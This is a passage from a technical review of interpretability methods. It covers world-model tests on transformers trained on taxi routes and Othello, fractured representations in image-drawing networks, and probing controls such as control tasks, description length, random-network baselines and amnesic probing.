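In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar mismatch in navigation. They built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and used it, along with a dataset of New York taxi rides, to generate turn-by-turn directions. They trained transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes with random variation to imitate traffic, and on random walks.

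The networks predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. A linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases.

Checking whether a model's next moves are legal is a weak test of whether it represents the board. Suppose Connect 4 were played on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and the players kept dropping discs until the grid was full. A program that picked columns at random, without any information about the board, would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

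Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward routes are legal after both. In a test called sequence compression, the researchers sampled 30 continuations that a network allowed after the first route and checked whether it also allowed them after the second. A continuation counted as allowed if the network gave every turn a probability above 1%, and a single disagreement counted as a failure. A companion test, sequence distinction, checks whether the network allows different continuations from different places.

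The researchers also introduced detours. At each step, with some fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one:

| Training routes | Compression score | Legal routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with variation | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

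The researchers then reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever possible and added false ones only when a route required them. The resulting map had many false streets, including some labelled northwest that ran east and others that would need flyovers. To check whether a network with a good map could have produced this result through occasional errors, the researchers inserted errors at the same rate into routes from the true map. The reconstruction from these routes looked much more like Manhattan.

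But the network with this strange map handled detours well, completing 97% of its routes legally even when half of its turns were replaced at random. An incoherent map doesn't by itself predict failure on a given task. The compression score was a better predictor, since the network that scored highest was also the most robust, though the comparison covers only three networks.

The distinction test may be unfair to networks trained on shortest routes. Even with a perfect map, a network that recommended only efficient routes would give low probabilities to legal but roundabout turns, which would lower its score. The compression test is fairer, because an efficient planner should continue the same way from the same place however it got there. Both tests depend on where researchers set the probability threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes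 a method that avoids this threshold.

### Networks that draw the same picture

The orbit and taxi experiments infer structure from behaviour. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) looked inside networks small enough for a person to see everything they compute. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputting a colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's response to every possible input. Plotting one neuron's activation at every pixel also gives a picture, so a person can see how the network builds the drawing neuron by neuron.

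Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. The site showed 15 images at a time, the visitor chose favourites, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated or combined the networks that generated them, sometimes adding neurons. One series of choices produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into standard layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a network of the same shape from random weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, until it drew a practically identical skull.

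In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides match only in the final output.

The researchers then varied single weights and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, the changes distorted the image. They found the same contrast in networks that draw a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung only the stem, while in the trained network, weights that changed the apple's size also altered its stem.

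Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' representations fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured when separate mechanisms handle what could be a single concept, such as the shape shared by the two halves of a skull. It is entangled when things that ought to vary independently change together, such as the apple and its stem. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations, perhaps in large models too, and that this harms generalisation, creativity and further learning. The opposite ideal is a "unified factored" representation, which has one mechanism per concept and keeps independent concepts separate.

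Because the structure could lie in combinations of neurons rather than single ones, the researchers recombined the trained network's activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The resulting pictures looked slightly better organised but far less orderly than the evolved network's. Changing weights in random directions, which doesn't favour individual neurons, also gave meaningful variations in the evolved network and distortions in the trained one. Networks with a more conventional activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output, showed the same disorder.

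The cause of the difference is less clear. Picbreeder's visitors probably favoured symmetric images, its networks grew gradually, and in this lineage symmetry appeared long before the skull did. Gradient descent had none of these advantages. In a 2011 experiment, Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce its images as fixed targets, without human choices. The resulting networks were much larger than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that aiming at a fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

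### Testing the diagnostics on known cases

These diagnostics need both a known-answer test, to show that they can find structure when it exists, and a null model.

The taxi experiment's tests have the best evidence of this kind. An untrained transformer scores 0 on all of them and the true map scores 1. A trained network can also pass. A transformer trained on randomly generated games of Othello, a board game, scored between 0.98 and 1.00, while one trained on championship games scored 0 on compression. A detour test, which replaced half of the moves at random, supported this distinction. The network trained on random games produced legal games 99% of the time, compared with 1% for the network trained on championship games.

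The inductive bias probe has weaker support. Its successful case in the force experiment was a lookup table that found the two most similar known states, which doesn't show that a trained transformer could pass. Its null models are more worrying:

| Transformer | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| Five-square line, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Five-square line, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 |
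| Othello, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, trained | 0.70 | 0.62 |

On Othello, the untrained transformer scored at least as well as the trained one on both bias measures. But when the researchers fine-tuned both networks to judge which colour had more pieces, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%, so training had evidently taught the network something useful that these measures did not reflect.

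Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better bias scores also did better on three such tasks, with correlations of about 0.48 to 0.96 for accuracy, but they omit the signs. The correlations calculated from the paper's tables, across all ten trained and untrained networks, are nearly the same size but negative, so networks with higher bias scores tended to be less accurate. Much of this negative correlation comes from one untrained network whose predictions varied so much that it scored 0.99 for distinguishing boards. The correlations are therefore not evidence that the bias scores predict success on new tasks.

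The probe is more convincing when it compares two candidate structures within the same network. On the five-square line, the three inner squares all allow the same moves. The trained transformer distinguished these squares from one another less well (0.63) than it distinguished squares with different legal moves (0.71). This fits its training, since predicting a legal next move doesn't require distinguishing the inner squares.

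Among the image networks, the evolved skull network is the example of good structure, and earlier research found similar organisation in other Picbreeder networks. But Kumar and colleagues judged by eye how fractured the representations were, and have no numerical score to compare with a null model's. They chose which weight changes to illustrate, aiming to show both methods at their best, and published the full set so that others could check.

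### Does good structure come with scale?

The most plausible defence of the link between performance and good representations is that training put too little pressure on these networks to learn general structure. A network that draws one skull can store each side separately without lowering its score. If it had to draw millions of faces, a shared mechanism for both sides would be much more efficient. The taxi results fit this idea, since the network trained on the largest and most varied set of routes did best. So does *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), which trained transformers on sequences from several independent processes. The correct representations were known in advance. One covering every combination would vary in 242 dimensions, while one that kept the processes apart needed only 10. The networks learned to keep them apart. Some researchers make the broader claim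 that networks' representations converge as they scale.

Kumar and colleagues take this reply seriously. They found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such sums right with every type of object, and they accept that it may have merged separate procedures into one. They have three answers:

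- Correct outputs can't settle the matter, because the trained skull is also perfect. GPT-4 might just have enough separate procedures to cover more cases.
- Networks do sometimes move from memorised answers to a general method late in training, which researchers call grokking, but this depends on the training settings, and nobody knows how often it happens in large models.
- Data will always be scarce at the frontiers of knowledge, where general principles matter most.

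The first answer is right, but it means a model's mistakes are only indirect evidence of fracture. Researchers can test the third. If fracture matters in practice, models should do unusually badly on new research problems compared with familiar ones, and success on the new problems would count against that idea.

Language models provide some more direct evidence. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that they often store a fact separately for different kinds of task. Facts learned through fill-in-the-blank questions reliably became available for open questions too, but facts learned through multiple choice appeared late or not at all when the model had to complete a sentence. Disabling the parameters that encoded facts for one task reduced performance on some other tasks but not on the rest. This looks like fracture, though it concerns stored facts rather than general skills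 like arithmetic.

The October 2026 revision of Kumar and colleagues' paper doesn't resolve the question of scale. Its examples from large models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and it leaves the most relevant experiment to future work. That experiment would train one network to draw two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether a shared representation of symmetry appears. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), published the following month, tries to encourage regular representations directly by learning an extra training objective that rewards them.

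## Part-of-speech probes and random-label controls

A word's part of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on) is one of the easiest properties to decode from a language model. A linear probe can decode it from ELMo, a 2018 model, with 97.2% accuracy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) showed that this score is weak evidence on its own, because probes could also learn labels unrelated to grammar.

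### Random labels for words

ELMo gives each word in a sentence a vector at every layer. The layer 0 vector doesn't depend on context, so "love" has the same vector in "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". The vectors at the two layers above it also depend on the rest of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on about 40,000 English sentences in which every word had one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

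Most words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe could therefore do well by working out which word a vector stands for and recalling that word's usual tag. To measure how well a probe can memorise words, Hewitt and Liang built a control task:

1. List every distinct word in the text.
2. Give each word one of the 45 tags at random, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags.
3. Label every occurrence of the word with its random tag, whatever the sentence.
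4. Train a probe of the same design on these labels and test it on other sentences.

If "dog" draws the tag for past-tense verbs, it keeps that tag everywhere. Nothing about dogs or grammar predicts this, so the probe has to memorise it. For words that weren't in its training data, it can only guess. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

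Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with a multilayer probe, a small neural network that can learn more complicated rules. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the results were:

- Linear: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- Multilayer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The multilayer probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, didn't improve its selectivity.

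Low selectivity doesn't mean that the information is missing. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a multilayer probe scored 92.3%, compared with 93.0% on the control. But it beat a simpler probe by 3.3 points on the real task, so it may have found information that the simpler probe couldn't extract.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two contextual layers with a baseline that kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through an untrained layer:

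| Representation | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | Multilayer accuracy | Multilayer selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes on ELMo's first layer are slightly more accurate than probes on its second, whose accuracy is hardly distinguishable from that of the untrained baseline. But probes on the second layer are clearly the most selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity because that layer is closer to the word vectors, which makes word identity easier to read. Probes on the second layer reach similar accuracy while relying less on word identity, so they probably use something ELMo learned about context.

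This argument depends on the comparison with the baseline because high selectivity alone can't show that a network's contextual layers learned parts of speech. The untrained layer has a linear selectivity of 20.6 even though it has learned nothing about context.

Subtracting one accuracy from another also makes the result less precise. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, used a worst-case bound from learning theory to estimate how much data probes need. By this bound, a linear probe on 4,096 activations needs about 40,000 training examples to keep the error within five points. The bound for a control-task difference is twice as wide, and its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the same precision would take about 160,000 examples. Worst-case bounds are pessimistic, but some probing datasets have only a few hundred examples.

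### The data-processing objection

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes grammar or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, replied that information theory makes no such distinction. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a tag T and a representation R:

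I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

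The same definition has a more awkward consequence, because of a theorem called the data-processing inequality. It holds that processing data can't add information about anything. Applied to a language model, the argument goes:

1. The model computes R from the sentence S and nothing else, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).
2. Different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle someone could reconstruct S from R. Reconstruction is also processing, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).
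3. The two quantities are therefore equal.

If a model maps different sentences to different activations, those activations hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentences do. This is true even if the model's weights are random. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language and nothing about the representation.

They also object to control tasks themselves. The ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. But people have to memorise words to know a language, so it's unclear why a probe shouldn't memorise them too.

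The two sides also interpret probes' mistakes differently. Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probe often wrongly tagged the second word of company names like "Environmental Systems" as a plural proper noun. They suspected that the probe was combining signs that the word was plural with signs that it was a name, in a way ELMo didn't. Pimentel and colleagues answered that the more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall, and so is less likely to mislead.

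Instead of random labels, they propose a control function, which degrades the representation and leaves the labels alone. Their main one replaces each BERT vector, which depends on context, with a fastText vector, which is the same for a word in every sentence. The information lost is the gain from context:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

where c is the control function. In English, the tags had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. After seeing BERT's vectors, the best probe had 0.23 bits left, compared with 0.39 for fastText. The gain was therefore 0.16 bits, or about 4% of the total.

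BERT's gain over fastText was positive in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. By the data-processing inequality, a true gain can't be negative, but real probes learn from limited data, and in Turkish they learned the tags better from fastText than from BERT. The experiment therefore measured both how much information there was and how easily probes could extract it. Pimentel and colleagues recognise this and urge researchers to define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

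### Measuring ease of extraction

The data-processing objection is right about mutual information, but most people want a probe to measure something else. An encrypted message carries all the information in the original, yet it is useless to someone without the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses encryption to motivate usable information, which is how much a representation reduces the uncertainty of the best predictor in a chosen family, such as all linear probes.

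Decrypting a message adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it makes the information usable. Similarly, a layer can hold more usable information about parts of speech than the raw text does. If the family of allowed predictors includes every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. Under certain restrictions, it becomes R².

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, the information usable beyond what another variable provides. If that variable is the word itself, this is close to what Hewitt and Liang wanted to know. However, the result depends on the type of probe, since a multilayer probe may be able to use a property encoded in a highly nonlinear way when a linear probe can't.

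Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction as the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. One of their two methods works like this:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without any prediction. With 45 possible tags, each costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.
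2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the tags sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. If the probe gave the correct tag probability p, sending it costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.
4. They repeat the last two steps with larger and larger batches until Bob has every tag.

The total is the description length. It is short if the probe learns a good rule from a few examples, and long if the probe must see most words before it can tag them. Voita and Titov's other method also accounts for the size of the probe, by adding the bits needed to send its weights. The two methods gave similar results.

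They tested description length on ELMo with the real and random tags, using a multilayer probe:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Thousands of bits, real tags | Thousands of bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, probably because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag sometimes depends on context that layer 0 lacks. But description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 75% higher for the random tags, so it still distinguished memorising from learning a pattern. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random tags in eight, but their description was never shorter. Description length was also more reliable across random seeds. Layer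 1 always had a shorter description than layer 2, whereas the layer with the higher accuracy depended on the seed.

Description length and selectivity give different answers about which layer is best. In this table, layer 2 has the higher selectivity (7.9 against 5.6), but layer 1 needs fewer bits to encode the real tags. Selectivity is higher when parts of speech are easy to read from a layer, but also when word identity is hard to read. Description length is therefore a more direct measure of where parts of speech are easiest to extract, though it still depends on the type of probe.

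### Do the controls measure the probe?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's original question. They write a probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible predictions given R. A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well, so these are separate things after all.

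Zhu and Rudzicz then compare control tasks with control functions. Both methods subtract one loss from another, and the remaining error depends on how much better the probe fits the real task than the control. They conclude that the two methods are equivalent, apart from constants, if the randomisation is perfect. Belinkov's survey repeats this conclusion.

The evidence that the two criteria agree is fairly weak. The proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation, but with their default settings Hewitt and Liang's probes predicted 71% to 93% of them correctly. Zhu and Rudzicz also ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria, and the correlation between the rankings was only 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. They point out that correlations were about as low (0.06 to 0.18) between rankings by the same criterion when it was computed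 from accuracy and from loss. This suggests that all these criteria are noisy guides to choosing a probe, rather than that they agree.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a more basic problem with selectivity. They decoded parts of speech from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, using a linear probe, a multilayer probe and a prompting method. For prompting, they trained a series of vectors to place before the sentence and read the tag from GPT-2's own prediction of what comes next. They repeated everything on a GPT-2 with random weights:

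| Method | Real tags, trained | Random tags, trained | Selectivity, trained | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Multilayer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Accuracy on random tags was 13 to 67 points lower on the untrained network than on the trained one, so it does not depend only on the probe. To memorise a tag for each word, a probe has to recognise the word, and trained representations make this easier. Low selectivity can therefore come from a representation in which words are easy to identify, as well as from a probe that is too powerful. Comparing selectivity across layers or models is risky for this reason.

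Selectivity also ranks prompting last, although prompting seems to learn the least on its own. On the untrained network, it scored barely above the 12.6% that would come from always guessing the most common tag. This result isn't decisive, because prompting works through the network's own computations and random weights may prevent it from learning anything, as Li and colleagues suggest. Selectivity is still useful for checking whether a probe does more than look up words, but it doesn't isolate what the probe contributes.

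### Randomly initialised networks as null models

In a control task, researchers train the probe on the same network's representations but with random labels. They can also use the original labels with a randomly initialised network to see what the network's training added.

Probe accuracy on a randomised network depends heavily on which parts are random. Hewitt and Liang's baseline kept ELMo's trained word vectors, and probes on it reached 96% to 97%. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, and their linear and multilayer probes reached only 39% and 48%. The experiments differ in other ways, but much of the gap probably comes from the trained word vectors. Comparing a trained network with a baseline that keeps these vectors tests what the layers above them learned, rather than the effect of training as a whole, which requires a fully random baseline.

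Accuracy can also understate the effect of training. Voita and Titov used a baseline like Hewitt and Liang's on another dataset. A probe on ELMo's first contextual layer reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 95.7% on the randomised version, but describing the tags took 53% more bits with the randomised version.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. A probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a BERT with random weights, and many directions in those activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations. Effects that are large compared with guessing but no larger than a random network would give are harder to deal with.

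The proposed test trains the same probe on many copies of the network, each with different random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 4 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, which is also just under 0.05, so the test doesn't have to be expensive. The paper applies it with 100 copies to three properties:

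- *Sentiment in BERT.* Probes on every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.
- *Parts of speech in BERT.* Only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat a rule that always picks the most common tag.
- *The coordinates of places in Pythia, a small language model.* The random copies kept the trained word embeddings, which already predicted location fairly well. The last layers of the trained network still beat the copies clearly.

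The sentiment result shows that beating chance on this task is no evidence that training produced the information. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the probes had only 1,000 sentences to work with and the trained network's advantage grew in later layers. The paper adds a similar caution about parts of speech, which can still be decoded from the other layers because the word embeddings already contain much of this information.

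The paper separates four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- *Estimation error.* The result changes with the random seed, dataset or settings, or comes from running many tests without correcting for them.
- *Misspecification.* Even the best explanation of the kind allowed fits the network badly. For example, a linear probe may miss a property that the network encodes nonlinearly.
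- *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between measure and claim.* A researcher measures one thing and reports another, such as treating decodability as evidence that the network computes a property.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models can deal with much of the mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem and illustrates it with a tiny network that copies an input bit to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone leaves the output unchanged. The explanations "only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" all reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. But setting A alone to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the claim that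 only B matters. The same test on B rules out the claim that only A matters.

The paper argues that non-identifiability causes most such failures, including the apparently meaningful features that sparse autoencoders find in random networks. The part-of-speech dispute looks more like a mismatch between measurements and claims. Researchers had good measurements of how well probes could predict tags, but used them to support claims about what ELMo and BERT had learned. Neither random-label nor random-network controls can show whether a network uses the decoded information.

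### A control for token position

Hewitt and Liang's random labels are designed for properties of single words. Belinkov notes that it's less clear how to apply them to whole sentences, where there is no single word to memorise. One solution is to decide what a probe might exploit in a particular experiment and design the random labels accordingly.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had each model reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks and recorded its activations at every token. Then they inserted each recorded activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes predicted these labels with an average AUROC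 of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen, on questions that weren't in the probes' training data.

The probes might have been detecting only each token's position in the reasoning, since activations from earlier tokens tend to recover the answer more often. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained control probes on two sets of altered labels. In one, every activation at a given position got the same random label, so a probe could succeed only by detecting position. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position kept its true success rate but the labels no longer depended on anything else about the activation.

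| | Real labels | One random label per position | Labels shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

For LLaMA, selectivity against the shuffled labels is 0.836 − 0.552 = 0.284. The shuffled labels are the better control because they show how well a probe could do using the real relationship between position and success. The real probe scored higher than this control in all 50 combinations of task and model. The margin was only 0.042 for Qwen on a task about judging causes, where the real probe was close to chance.

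Position therefore explains little of the probes' success. Other differences between activations at the same position could still explain it, such as whether the token is a number or part of a final answer. Testing for these would require another set of labels, shuffled among tokens of the same kind.

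## Removing a property to test whether the network uses it

A network can encode information that it never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by training networks on data where a property could not help with the task.

### Properties that can't help with the task

The networks had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To test whether the networks used tense, the researchers kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of 393,000, so that tense gave no clue to the answer. For comparison, they trained identical networks on random samples of the same size from the full data. They did the same for sentences with only singular subjects and for sentences with only singular objects.

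They then trained probes on the networks' sentence vectors, using other sentences in which the property varied. Guessing would score 50%. These are the results for one of the four network designs:

| Property | Probe accuracy, ordinary training data | Probe accuracy, property held constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

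In the other three designs, the gaps were also below three points. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When one network started with random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, holding tense constant made little difference.

The automatic tense filter agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got through. In a second experiment, which avoided this problem, networks compared the first letters of two strings of a's and b's, and the researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" was noise, but probes still detected it well above chance. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a low probe score can be more informative than a high one, because a network can't use information that its representations don't contain.

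Information can also be present when a network's answer is wrong. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that language models can encode the direction of causation in their activations while their yes-or-no answers fail to express it. The information may still reach the model's output scores in such cases, as an example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows. If a model always gives option A a score of 2, and gives option B a score of 1 when B is correct and 0 when it isn't, it will always answer A, but its score for B will show which option is correct.

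### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed deleting a property from a network's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, it should predict them less well when that information is gone. The method has six steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the direction that the probe reads from every activation vector.
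3. Train a new probe on what remains, and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new probe is at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the network and measure its accuracy at predicting words.
6. Start again with the original activations, remove the same number of random directions, and compare.

The first four steps are called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. If the probe has weights w, each removal replaces the activations h with

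h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The plural probe in the first section had w = (2, −1) and classified the noun with activations (1.2, 0.3) as plural. For this noun, w·h is 2.1 and w·w is 5, so

h′ = (1.2, 0.3) − 0.42 × (2, −1) = (0.36, 0.72)

The same calculation moves the singular noun from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.38, 0.76). w·h′ is now 0 for both nouns, so the probe can't tell them apart. Every vector now lies on a single line. If a second probe could still separate the nouns along that line, removing its direction would reduce every vector to zero.

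BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, which allows more rounds of removal. But each round removes one direction per label, so erasing a property with many labels can remove most of the dimensions.

### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues removed six properties from BERT's last layer. Before removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which was easy because the words were in its input.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
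|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Types of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could decode phrase boundaries quite well, but removing the boundary information from BERT did no harm. They also found practically no correlation between how accurately a probe decodes a property and how much BERT's word accuracy drops when that property is removed (the rank correlation is about −0.09).

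That result depends on how the probes are scored. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy, but always guessing the most common label would already score 86.1%. If the properties are ranked by how far each probe beats such guessing, the correlation with the drop rises to 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a network can leave decodable information unused.

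The researchers also hid each word before BERT predicted it, as in BERT's original training. Accuracy started at about 57%. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered it to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Removing dependency labels lowered it to 4.7%, but removing random directions did the same, so this test gives no evidence that BERT uses those labels. Removing phrase boundaries now had a small effect, lowering accuracy by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions.

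Another control tests whether the removal did other damage. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back as an extra input and retrained the step that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the loss. When the words to be predicted were hidden from BERT, accuracy recovered to only 20.5% for dependency labels. For the 12 parts of speech it reached 66.5%, above the original 57%, because the label of a hidden word gives information that BERT never had. A full recovery could therefore conceal other damage.

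### Removing too much or too little

INLP removes only the information that linear probes can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers still decoded part of speech with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal.

Removing a property can also destroy other information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) illustrates this with a network whose activations consist of two numbers, one for a person's profession (p) and one for their gender (g). A classifier predicts profession from the sign of p alone. A perfect gender probe would use only g, so removing its direction would leave p unchanged.

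But if profession and gender are correlated in the training data, the probe may read both. Suppose its weights are (1, 1). Removing that direction turns (p, g) into

((p − g)/2, (g − p)/2)

Suppose two people in the same profession have activations (1, 2) and (1, −2). Removing "gender" changes their first numbers to −0.5 and 1.5, so the previously fair classifier now depends on gender and assigns them different professions.

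Kumar and colleagues prove that a gender probe can also use profession, even when the gender feature alone would let it classify everyone correctly. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the closest examples. If profession also separates those closest examples by gender, using it widens the margin. They also prove that enough rounds of INLP can erase the whole representation.

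The proof assumes a simplified network, so the paper also includes experiments without its assumptions. The experiments trained classifiers on data in which a concept never varied, which gave them no reason to use it, and then removed the concept with INLP. A good removal method should have changed almost nothing. One classifier detected whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever contradiction and negation were correlated in the data used for removal, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. In the experiments on two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%.

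Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that these classifiers used the concept. Comparing the result with random directions doesn't solve the problem, because removing what a probe has learned from a correlate is more likely to damage the features the task needs than removing a random direction. Stopping early doesn't reliably solve it either. In an artificial dataset, when a classifier's accuracy had only just begun to drop, it already depended more on the concept than before.

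Adversarial removal, which trains a network so that a probe can't decode the concept, had the opposite problem of removing too little. It reduced the contradiction classifier's dependence on negation but left much of it in place, and it produced no significant reduction on the other datasets. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept, which is a known-answer test.

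### Changing a property instead of deleting it

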